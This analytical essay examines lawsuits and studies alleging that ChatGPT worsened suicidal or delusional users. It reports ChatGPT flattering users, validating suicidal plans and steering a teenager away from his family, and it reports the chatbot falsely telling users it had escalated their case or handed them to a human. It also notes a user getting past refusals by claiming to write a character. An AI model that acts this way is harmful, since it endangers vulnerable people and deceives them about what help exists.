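| Canadian plaintiff's daughter, 24 | About 18 months | Press accounts of the complaint | ChatGPT encouraged suicidal thoughts and did not intervene |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | From 2023 to April 2026 | A count of two terms and a few phrases | ChatGPT taught him that life was suffering |

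OpenAI's public responses have been mostly general. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company called the suits filed in November 2025 "an incredibly heartbreaking situation." In its Raine answer, OpenAI addressed what ChatGPT wrote to a particular person, but it did not do so in that statement or in its defense that ChatGPT is a service.

### Mathias Habib's philosophical conversations

Mathias Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family's suit, as reported by Focal News, alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas unprompted. In late March 2026, Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. According to the suit, ChatGPT continued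 the conversation and did not contact emergency services. It also allegedly romanticized death, writing that ancient figures such as Seneca died in "classic Stoic fashion."

Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, goes further and says the chatbot led him "unprompted, into philosophical conversations." That is hard to reconcile with the book, because he invited a philosophical conversation by bringing up Marcus Aurelius. The narrower allegation, that he raised Stoicism and ChatGPT added the despair, is more plausible and more serious. An analyst could test it by recording who first mentioned each of three topics: Stoicism, suffering and death.

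Mathias's father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, but the count does little to support the allegation. Eudaimonia is the Greek word for a good life and is often translated as "flourishing", so sixteen replies that each gave the word and its translation would be enough to reach 32. Both words are also central to Stoic ethics and would turn up in any long discussion of it. The published figure does not separate Mathias's uses from ChatGPT's.

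ChatGPT's statements about flourishing matter far more. The father told KQED that the conversations made his son believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The Stoics taught nearly the opposite, that good character is enough for a good life whatever else happens. If ChatGPT told Mathias that his virtues doomed him, it departed from the philosophy he had asked about, and the idea probably came from the software. If he reached that conclusion himself and ChatGPT validated it, the reply would still be harmful but would be weaker evidence that ChatGPT led him.

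On the back of a painting, Mathias wrote, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." The sentence combines a word from the chats with the belief his father describes, which suggests that the conversations had affected his thinking outside the chats. But if he wrote it before the three sessions, he may have brought the idea to ChatGPT.

The suit also alleges that ChatGPT complied on April 22, 2026, when Mathias asked for help scheduling posts because he wanted them to go out on social media once he was dead. This allegation needs the least interpretation because, if the transcript shows that he gave that reason, readers can see that the reply was dangerous without any theory about Stoicism.

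The dates also complicate the comparison with Raine. Tech Justice Law expects Habib to join the coordinated proceeding, which it says concerns GPT-4o's design. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a later model almost certainly generated the replies from March and April. OpenAI could argue that evidence about GPT-4o has no bearing on Mathias's death. The family could answer that the same fault survived a change of model, which would suggest that OpenAI chose to keep it. OpenAI's records would show which model he was using.

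### Zane Shamblin and Allan Brooks

Zane Shamblin, a recent university graduate, died by suicide in Texas in July 2025. His parents filed one of the seven suits of November 2025. The published excerpts come mostly from his last conversation with ChatGPT, which lasted more than four hours. He told it plainly what he intended to do. ChatGPT replied in the same casual, lowercase style he used, often with approval. Its last message included "rest easy, king. you did good."

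Shamblin's excerpts have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Habib's. They show that ChatGPT failed to respond safely on his last night, and readers don't have to interpret a metaphor to see it. But a four-hour conversation reveals little about ChatGPT's cumulative influence over the nearly two years before it. Habib's family alleges that their son's beliefs changed gradually, but has so far published few of the replies that would prove it.

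Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, survived and also sued in November 2025. His suit is part of the coordinated proceeding. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts the exchange at more than a million words and 300 hours. That would be about 14 hours a day over three weeks.

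Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read about Brooks in the *New York Times*, asked him for the transcript and studied all of it. He published his analysis in October 2025, the month before Brooks sued, so neither side's lawyers chose the passages in it.

Adler's most useful finding for a court is that ChatGPT made false statements about itself. When Brooks realized that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI," and later that the session had produced "multiple critical flags." Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to escalate conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

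ChatGPT's claims falsely reassured Brooks and don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about him. But he also contacted OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and quoting the conversations. Adler found that their replies were largely generic and included advice about personalization settings. Brooks's emails to support are far stronger evidence that the company had notice than anything ChatGPT wrote.

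Adler also ran safety classifiers on the conversation. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. More than 90% affirmed that he was special, Futurism reported. The margin of error on the first figure would be about five percentage points either way if the sample was 200 replies picked at random, but a sample from one stretch of the conversation would be much weaker evidence about the rest.

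The percentages also lack a baseline. The same classifiers might find frequent agreement in a conversation about planning a holiday. Adler argues that OpenAI had tools that could catch the problem but had not connected them to its other safeguards. But he calculated these scores afterward, so they do not show what OpenAI's own systems recorded.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Even if both statements are true, they do not rebut a claim about harm in May 2025.

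### Studies of many users' logs

Adler read one transcript. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers recruited participants between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey publicized on social media and by word of mouth. Other participants came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions.

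The researchers defined 28 codes, such as claims of a unique connection or expressions of suicidal thoughts. Because they had too many messages to read by hand, they used one of Google's Gemini models to judge each message along with the three before it. They checked a sample of 560 judgments against the majority view of three human readers. Agreement corrected for chance, measured by kappa, was 0.61 among the human readers and 0.57 between the model and the human majority.

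Those figures are respectable for such a subjective task, but half of the 560 messages were ones the model had already marked as matching a code. The other half, chosen at random, gives a better idea of the accuracy of the model's counts. In that half, the model found 49 matches across all the codes, roughly double the 25 found by the human majority. The error varied widely by code, and for chatbot messages that misrepresented what the chatbot could do, the kappa between the model and the humans was only 0.08.

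The study's headline percentages are approximate. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, though the paper also gives a figure above 80%. Two users supplied 48% of the messages, so any percentage of the pooled total mostly describes a few people. The team adjusted for this in some of its results by averaging across participants.

The results on suicide are more reliable because two researchers read all 81 messages the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. After those 69, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time (about seven cases). The check removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed. The researchers had also set a high threshold for marking a message as suicidal, so the results probably leave out users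 who hinted at suicide without naming it.

Even if some messages were missed, 69 is a tiny share of the roughly 181,000 the users sent, about one in 2,600. A complaint about any of these people would probably include several of the 69 and very few of the others.

Most of the messages whose model could be identified came from GPT-4o, but 11.8% came from GPT-5. The newer model also produced sycophantic and delusional replies, though the team had too little data to say whether it did so less often. This gives some support to the argument that a fault can persist from one model to the next, which the Habib family may need to show.

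The same group studied who was influencing whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another later on, and how quickly the effect faded. In their model, the effect after *k* further turns by the person or chatbot affected is:

effect = β × e^(−λ*k*)

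Here β is the initial strength and λ is the rate of decay. Half the effect is gone after 0.693/λ turns.

| Whose message affects whose | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half the effect is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's affects the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| The chatbot's affects the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| The user's affects the user's own | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| The chatbot's affects its own | 1.25 | 2.52 |

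A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier replies raised the odds of a delusional statement more than sevenfold. This is consistent with the explanation that a model continues the pattern of its own past replies.

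Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot had no effect on the user, which is close to OpenAI's position in Raine. This version matched the data significantly worse. They call the result statistical dependence over time, not proof of causation, because something neither the user nor the chatbot mentioned, such as a worsening illness, could drive both sides of the conversation.

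Another possible problem is that the program labeled each message using the three before it as context. It may therefore have been more likely to label an ambiguous user message delusional just after a delusional reply, which would look like the chatbot had influenced the user even if it hadn't. Relabeling the users' messages with the chatbot's replies hidden would show how much this matters.

Neither study is entirely separate from the litigation. Moore and colleagues thank Brooks, now a plaintiff, for helping connect them with participants, and acknowledge a gift from OpenAI, the defendant. Because the logs are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 19 users is suing. If several are, the study describes some of the same evidence as the lawsuits and does not independently confirm it.

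### What repetition could show about design

Similar replies may appear in different transcripts because the product tends to produce them, because the users wrote similar things, as lonely or depressed people often do, or because the lawyers looked for the same kind of reply each time. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought Garcia's suit, the seven suits of November 2025 and Habib, so some of the resemblance between complaints surely comes from shared drafting.

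The most informative repetitions are those one would not expect from the user's mood or the lawyers' theory, such as ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks. In the published excerpts of Shamblin's last conversation, ChatGPT also told him that it was letting a human take over. When he asked, it admitted that it could not. Both men received an invented promise of human help, although Brooks was middle-aged with a mathematical delusion and Shamblin was a suicidal graduate. Adler found the Brooks example before there was a lawsuit. Two cases are very few, but an expert could search the other transcripts for similar promises.

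Garcia alleges that Character.AI drew a teenager away from other people, and the Raines allege the same of ChatGPT, though the two products come from different companies and have different models and instructions. According to Michigan Public, members of a support group for users have also reported unsettling conversations with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If all these products share a fault, the cause may be a common way of training models to please people. That would make it harder to blame one company's decision, though a company is not excused because its competitors are also careless.

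A difference between products could help plaintiffs more. When California juries decide whether a product is defective, they may consider whether a safer design was feasible, and a competitor that handled the same messages well would be evidence that it was. Nolan reports that Gemini helped Brooks break free of his delusion. But Gemini had not taken part in the preceding million words of conversation, so it may have answered better because it started fresh, not because it was a better model. A fair test would give both models the same conversation history.

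### Why the cases are a selected sample

Suppose a million people discuss suicide with a chatbot, and 200 of them receive replies urging them to keep it secret. If lawyers file 30 suits for people in that group, every complaint will contain such a reply. The 30 complaints would look the same if 200,000 people had received such replies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the suits whether the failure affects one in 5,000 of these users or one in five, and adding more suits chosen the same way would not help.

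Wrongful death cases are expensive, so lawyers prefer clients with a long, clear transcript and a terrible reply near the end. A family whose child deleted the conversations may never find a lawyer, and one whose child received sensible advice has little reason to look for one. People whom a chatbot helped do not sue, so a collection of complaints leaves out their experiences. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the bot had kept them from attempting suicide. The study relied on users' own accounts and collected its data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence about the products in these lawsuits.

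The plaintiffs are also a tiny and untypical fraction of the people who may be in difficulty. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which is 560,000 people a week based on the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time. Many would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate depends on OpenAI's own methods, which NPR said it could not verify. But the true number could be far smaller and still greatly exceed the number of suits.

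Company statistics have their own bias. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A company can choose which period to measure and when to announce the results, much as a lawyer chooses which replies to quote.

A better comparison would start with users chosen before anyone knew what had happened to them. OpenAI could draw a random sample of accounts in which someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and independent readers could code the replies by the same rules they apply to the plaintiffs' transcripts. Moore and colleagues propose something similar, asking companies to share anonymized records with outside researchers, including borderline conversations in which nobody reported harm.

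## Testing whether the conversations caused the harm

The Raines and the other bereaved families have to prove that ChatGPT's failures caused a particular death. Coding a random sample of accounts would show only how often ChatGPT fails people who tell it they are suicidal. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that such negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

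### Four claims that need different evidence

Discussions of these cases often run together four claims about a chatbot and a death. The table separates them.

| Claim | What the transcript can prove alone | What else a plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sent the reply | Nearly all of it, if the copy is genuine and complete | The company's record, if users could edit replies |
| The company knew or should have known of the danger | Only that the user disclosed the danger to the software | Stored safety scores, test results, internal messages |
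| The conversation influenced the person | That the user's messages changed after certain replies | Journals, messages to friends, witnesses |
| Without the company's wrongful conduct, the harm would not have happened | Very little | Medical history, other influences, usually an expert |

On March 27, ChatGPT asked Adam Raine not to leave evidence of his plans in his room. The transcript proves that ChatGPT sent this request and that Adam had told it he wanted someone to stop him, but not that any employee knew. Showing that he kept the evidence hidden because of the reply requires knowing what he did next. Showing that his parents would otherwise have found it, understood it and got him help in time requires facts about the household that no chat log contains.

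In August 2024, a month before Adam started using ChatGPT, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4o which warned that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction" (quoted in Tuquero, 2025, a PolitiFact article). The report shows that OpenAI had considered emotional attachment, but a plaintiff would still need evidence that the company understood the risk of suicide.

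### The substantial-factor test

California's standard jury instruction on causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as conduct that a reasonable person would say helped bring about the harm. The contribution must be more than "remote or trivial," but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds what lawyers call the "but for" test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

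The wording of jury instructions on causation can decide a case. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the parents of a 12-year-old boy who had drowned in a lake sued the people who had taken him there. The jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court rejected the instruction the jury had heard, partly because "proximate" could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest to the death in time or space. In a suicide case, that is always the person's own act, so jurors who made that mistake would not consider whether the chatbot was also a cause.

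The Raines must prove that OpenAI's conduct more likely than not caused Adam's death. If jurors think there is a 60% chance that he would have lived had OpenAI acted properly, his parents have proved this part of their case. If the chances are even, they lose, and the judge should not leave the question to the jury. But the parents do not have to rule out every other explanation, and ChatGPT's contribution does not have to be large. The Judicial Council of California quotes a ruling that even "a very minor force" is a substantial factor if it does cause harm.

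The test applies only to the company's wrongful conduct. Jurors would ask whether Adam would have lived if OpenAI had sold a reasonably safe version of ChatGPT, for example one that kept urging him to tell his family and refused his practical questions, not whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed. The comparison changes with the legal claim. For failure to warn, the question is what Adam or his parents would have done after reading a proper warning, and the chat log contains almost no evidence about the parents.

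Depression or a family quarrel does not excuse a company whose negligence also contributed to the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025) tells jurors that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor is still responsible even if another person or event was also a substantial factor. Judges have to adapt that instruction for product liability claims.

OpenAI will want the jury to hear the optional "but for" sentence. It could rely on *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver blamed a defect in her car for her ankle injuries. General Motors presented evidence that the crash would have broken her ankles anyway, and the California Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to an instruction on that defense. OpenAI's equivalent argument would be that Adam would have died from his illness whatever ChatGPT wrote.

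Judges leave the sentence out when each of several independent causes would have been enough alone to produce the harm, as with a smoker who also inhaled asbestos. The Raines could try to use that exception, but it fits their case poorly. They allege that ChatGPT worsened Adam's despair and cut him off from help, which would make the chatbot and his illness combined causes rather than independent ones.

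### When suicide breaks the chain of causation

Even if the conversations contributed to a death, the company can argue that the person's own decision relieves it of legal responsibility. The leading early California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (Court of Appeal, 1960). Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had harassed and humiliated him with threats and accusations until he took his own life. The court rejected the older view that suicide always breaks the chain of causation and adopted two rules.

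A defendant who intended to cause serious distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the suicide was not foreseeable and the person who died knew what they were doing. A defendant who was only negligent may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person could have decided against suicide and refrained.

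The rule on intended harm may not help the Raines much, even though their amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct. The court in *Tate* said its rule would not apply to a deliberate act by someone who did not intend to cause injury. An executive who removed a safeguard to make ChatGPT more popular would have acted deliberately without wanting any user to suffer. Unless the Raines prove that OpenAI intended to cause distress, they will probably have to meet the test for negligence.

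That test is hard to apply to a transcript. Adam discussed his plans for weeks, which OpenAI could cite as evidence of deliberate choice. His statement that he wanted someone to stop him suggests that his death was not inevitable, which helps his parents with the "but for" test, but it also suggests that he could still have chosen differently, which hurts them under *Tate*. Psychiatrists have complained about such tests for decades. McClung (1990), in *Suicide Cases in Civil Law*, concluded that courts interpreted the tests so differently that expert witnesses had no clear guidelines.

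The court in *Tate* left open what should happen when a voluntary suicide was foreseeable. The answer in a later case, *Green v. Healthcare Services* (2021), is much better for the families. Jeffrey Green entered a nonmedical drug rehabilitation center in Anaheim and said at intake that he was not suicidal. He later wrote that he would be suicidal if he left. A psychologist assessed him, concluded that he was not suicidal and placed him under observation. He died by suicide soon afterward. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide may not assert* (2026), the appeals court held that a suicide can relieve a defendant of liability only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. The jury had necessarily found that Green's suicide was reasonably foreseeable when it found the center negligent.

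OpenAI can reply that a treatment center takes people into its care and a chatbot company does not. In 1960, the *Tate* court treated hospitals separately, along with other special relationships. The Raines can answer that Adam described actual attempts to ChatGPT, which was a much stronger warning than Green's center had. Their difficulty is showing that a warning typed into ChatGPT counts as a warning to OpenAI.

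The jury in *Green* assigned 65% of the fault to the center and 35% to Green. His share of the $3.9 million in damages comes to about $1.4 million. A California jury could also divide responsibility in *Raine*, but it would have to judge Adam by the standard of a reasonably careful person of his age and experience.

A judge can also end a case without a jury if no reasonable person could find causation. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a family sued Apple after a driver using FaceTime hit their car. A California appeals court held that the link between Apple's design and the crash was too remote. OpenAI may cite that decision, but ChatGPT generated the replies that the Raines complain about, whereas Apple supplied only the means for two people to talk.

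### OpenAI's defense and the family's replies

In its answer in Raine, OpenAI gives four main reasons, apart from the referrals to help, for its claim that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The first is his history. Bloomberg Law quotes the filing as saying he told ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" for several years before using it. OpenAI also says he had a history of depression and was taking a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

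J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told Tuquero that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said" and gave him a "last pep talk" in their final conversation. The family argues that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse, whatever it was when he opened the app. California law supports part of this argument, because a defendant who harms an unusually vulnerable person is responsible for the full harm, even if a healthier person would have escaped it. But Adam's vulnerability still makes it harder to show that he would have lived without the conversations.

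The timing is only suggestive. Adam said he had been having suicidal thoughts for about five years, and he died seven months after he started using ChatGPT. But suicide is much more common at 16 than at 11, so some children with early suicidal thoughts would reach a crisis at about 16 even without a chatbot.

OpenAI also argues that Adam obtained detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform and a website about it. Wade-Scott answers that ChatGPT gave him instructions too. OpenAI's argument is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT supplied dangerous information, because ChatGPT's version may have made no difference if Adam already had the same information. It barely weakens the claim that ChatGPT approved of his plans and discouraged him from telling his mother, because a web page could not have responded to what he said about her. The other AI platform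 might have, so its transcript would be valuable. If that platform answered similar messages by urging him to get help, OpenAI would find it harder to say that nothing better was possible. If it encouraged him as well, ChatGPT would be only one of two harmful influences.

The company also relies on Adam telling ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and been ignored. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that ChatGPT "counseled Adam away from telling his parents about his suicidal ideation," according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Both could be true, since someone who has tried to get help and failed may be especially easy to persuade that trying again is pointless. A relative's failure to notice would not excuse OpenAI if its own conduct was also a substantial factor.

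OpenAI's fourth argument is that Adam broke its rules. PC Gamer reported that the company's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm." TechSpot quotes OpenAI as claiming that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. Under the terms, people also use ChatGPT at their own risk and must not rely on its output as their only source of truth. Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." The family alleges that OpenAI had twice changed ChatGPT's rules so that it would keep talking about self-harm.

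Misuse is OpenAI's weakest argument. Under California product liability law, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that bans a use has plainly foreseen it. Jeffrey Green had also promised not to harm himself, in a "no harm contract" described by the California Court of Appeal (2021), and the jury still put most of the fault on the center. Adam's age is another problem for OpenAI, because California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. His conduct could still reduce the damages, particularly if jurors believe he deliberately got around ChatGPT's refusals.

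### How far either side can trust Adam's words

Three of OpenAI's four arguments depend on what Adam told ChatGPT. The company asks the court to believe what he said about his earlier suicidal thoughts, his other sources of information and the people who ignored him, but not his claim that he was writing a character. His parents want jurors to believe that he wanted someone to stop him, but to doubt that his family had ignored him.

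Both sides may be consistent, because people can lie about one thing and be truthful about another. Adam had an obvious reason to invent a character, since ChatGPT had just resisted his question. He had no obvious reason to invent suicidal thoughts at 11, though he might have misremembered when they began. The fairest approach is to ask of every important statement, whichever side it helps, whether he had something to gain by saying it, whether he said it more than once on different days, and whether it includes a detail that someone could check.

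The statement about being ignored fails the last of these tests, at least in the form OpenAI has made public, because it doesn't name anyone. It could refer to a friend who never answered a frank message, or to the time Adam leaned toward his mother, hoping she would notice an injury. Any written appeal to a friend should be on his phone, but the only record of the gesture would be his own account.

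ChatGPT may also have affected how he described other people. When he told it that his mother had not reacted, it agreed with his interpretation. If he later wrote that people had ignored his cries for help, he may have been repeating a view the chatbot had reinforced. Statements he made before ChatGPT gave an opinion on the subject are therefore better evidence of what happened at home.

The best-known quotation in the case also needs to be read with the message before it. ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had only met "the version of you you let him see," and the family presents this as an attempt to isolate Adam. The complaint gives no date, but Tuquero, who received parts of the transcript from the family, places the exchange on a Saturday in March. In the preceding message, Adam called ChatGPT his only friend and said of his brother, "he's friends with what I show him." He added that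 ChatGPT knew more about him than his brother did.

ChatGPT was therefore mostly repeating Adam's own idea. The exchange is still bad for OpenAI, because ChatGPT described itself as the friend who had seen everything when it could have suggested that he show his brother more. But it is much weaker evidence that the chatbot put the idea in his head than it seems from the quotation alone. The complaint also omits most of the reply, which was 384 words long.

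### Records, witnesses and the psychological autopsy

Evidence from outside the conversations can test both accounts. Medical records would show when a doctor first recorded depression, whether anyone asked Adam about suicide, and when he started or changed any medication. If his messages became darker within days of a change in dose, OpenAI's point about the medication would be much stronger. California normally keeps treatment records confidential, but makes an exception for relevant records when relatives sue over the patient's death.

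School records matter because Adam lost his place on the basketball team and, after a chronic illness got worse, moved to an online program. The move could explain some of his isolation and some of the rise in his ChatGPT use, because a student who learns at home sees fewer classmates and has more time to spend with a chatbot. If he was already withdrawing from friends before both changes, neither the move nor the increased use would explain why the withdrawal began.

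An investigator can put diagnoses, prescriptions, absences, quarrels, messages to friends, and the coded chatbot replies on one timeline, along with hours of sleep if a watch or phone recorded them. Records from other devices are useful partly because people write differently to different readers. If Adam made cheerful plans with a friend an hour after despairing to ChatGPT, a jury could infer that the chatbot drew out his worst thoughts or that he was honest only with the chatbot, and the friend might know which was true.

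A psychological autopsy uses such evidence to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind in a structured way. Researchers in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help the coroner classify unclear deaths. A clinician separately interviews relatives, friends, teachers and doctors about the person's mood, sleep, losses, drug use, plans and earlier suicide attempts. The clinician then compares their answers with the records and gives an opinion on what contributed to the death.

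Psychological autopsies have serious weaknesses. Everyone the clinician interviews already knows how the person died, and may remember ordinary sadness as a warning. Parents may feel guilty, and in a lawsuit they also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Friends may leave out a message they regret not answering. No one can check the conclusion with the person who died, so it is hard to know how often these opinions are wrong. Courts have still admitted them as evidence. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld the use of a psychiatrist's psychological autopsy in the trial of a mother whose abuse had allegedly contributed to her daughter's suicide.

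In a chatbot case, two clinicians could work separately, one with the transcript and one without. If the clinician without the transcript found a severe and worsening illness that explained the death, that would support OpenAI. If that clinician found a troubled but stable teenager and could not explain the last few weeks, the conversations would be a more plausible cause. Sewell Setzer's therapist unintentionally did part of this experiment when they blamed social media without knowing about Character.AI. The mistake suggests that clinicians can easily fill a gap in the evidence with a familiar explanation.

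### OpenAI's request for memorial records

The search for outside evidence became a public dispute in October 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for records of Adam's memorial services. Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief* quotes the document, which asked for "any videos or photographs taken, or eulogies given," as well as invitation and attendance lists and guestbooks. The family's lawyers called the request "unusual" and "intentional harassment." OpenAI also asked for a list of everyone who supervised Adam in the previous five years.

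OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for witnesses, because the Raines allege that ChatGPT cut their son off from other people. His friends, coaches and teachers can say whether and when he withdrew. Above the Law's *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* accepts that contacting people close to him would make sense but questions whether a memorial service is a proper place to find them.

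The memorial records would probably be poor evidence anyway. Many people who attend a teenager's memorial hardly knew him, and close friends may be too upset to come. Speakers usually avoid family conflict and illness, so a eulogy describing a happy boy would be weak evidence of how he was in his last months, and photographs of grieving relatives would be even weaker. OpenAI could get better information by asking the parents to name Adam's closest friends, teachers and doctors, and then questioning those people.

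California allows broad discovery, even of material that is useful only for finding other evidence, but a judge can limit a request whose burden clearly outweighs its likely value. The attendance list might pass that test if the parents could not otherwise identify his friends, but the videos and guestbooks probably should not. No ruling on the request has been reported. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would proceed by "only seeking information that's relevant to the case."

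### The Molly Russell inquest

A British coroner has already judged how months of online material affected a teenager who also had depression. Molly Russell died in November 2017, aged 14, after viewing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022, after a two-week inquest, Senior Coroner Andrew Walker concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content." He found that the material contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

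Like a transcript, the evidence was powerful because of how much material had accumulated. In her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100, or 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. A child psychiatrist told the inquest that he had been unable to sleep well for weeks after viewing the material. His reaction was evidence of how disturbing it was, but it could not show how Molly had reacted. The coroner also needed evidence about her life and state of mind to determine that.

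Walker found that Molly's depression and the online material had both contributed to her death. A California jury could similarly find that illness and a chatbot were both substantial factors. His "more than minimal" standard is also close to California's requirement that a factor be more than trivial. But he did not have to decide whether Molly would have lived without the posts, and a California jury might have to answer that question about a chatbot. British law also forbids a coroner from deciding civil liability, so his conclusion did not make Instagram or Pinterest legally responsible.

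The comparison is also imperfect because Molly saw posts that other people had made and software had selected, while Adam and Setzer received replies to their own messages. A chatbot's reply may be more persuasive because it responds to the user's own worries, but the user may also have done more to bring it about, since he chose the subject. The inquest is a useful precedent for weighing accumulated influence alongside an illness, but it does not show how strong a chatbot's influence is.

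### Replay tests

An expert can use a replay test to check whether the chatbot would have given a better reply if the company had designed it differently. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce a good reply on one run and a harmful reply on the next. The expert therefore feeds the recorded start of the conversation many times to both the original model and a safer version. Readers who don't know which version wrote each reply decide which ones are harmful, and the expert counts the results for each version.

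A hypothetical test, with all figures invented, could examine a turn in which a user says he might tell his mother how he feels.

| Version | Replays | Replies that discourage him | Share | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version he used | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 39% |
| A safer version | 100 | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |

The ranges do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The safer version would have prevented about 25 of every 30 harmful replies, or 83%. The company could have avoided the reply, in the sense that a feasible design made it much less likely. The test does not show whether the user would have told his mother after a better reply, or whether telling her would have saved him.

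Even the conclusion about the chatbot depends on how long the conversation is. If the safer version has an independent 5% risk of giving a harmful reply on each of ten similar turns, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For the original version, with a 30% risk per turn, it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Over those ten turns, the safer version would give an average of 0.5 harmful replies, compared with 3 for the original. This difference in averages matters more if the alleged harm came from repetition than if it came from one terrible reply.

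Replay tests are especially useful because developers often cannot explain an individual reply. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the usual tests for defective design may be a poor fit for language models, since no single line of code produces a given reply. A replay test avoids this problem by comparing how two whole systems behave.

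The result depends on where in the conversation the expert starts. If the expert replays a turn from late March, the safer version has to continue a conversation that already contains months of the original version's replies. Those replies may lead it to behave the same way, making it look less safe than it would have been without them. If the expert starts in September instead, the safer version's first different reply would have changed what the user wrote next, and nobody knows how. The expert could have a second model play the user, but its messages would only be a program's imitation of a teenager.

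Outside experts can no longer test GPT-4o in ChatGPT because OpenAI has retired it there. OpenAI may still have the model's files, and plaintiffs should ask the court to order the company to preserve them and allow supervised testing. Testing a newer model could show that a safer reply is possible now, but not how often GPT-4o gave the harmful one or whether OpenAI could have built the safer model in early 2025.

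Besides the files, the expert also needs the hidden instructions, the saved notes about the user, any uploaded images, the setting that controls randomness and any separate filter that checked the replies. If some of these are missing, the expert can repeat the test with several plausible substitutes. If the share of harmful replies stays between, say, 25% and 35% in every version, the missing information hardly matters. If the share ranges from 3% to 60%, the test is inconclusive.

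The expert can also check the reconstruction before using it, by replaying fifty harmless turns and comparing the results with the replies in the original transcript. If the reconstructed system writes long, formal answers where the original wrote short, affectionate ones, it is missing something important, and its harmful replies deserve little weight.

### What population studies can add

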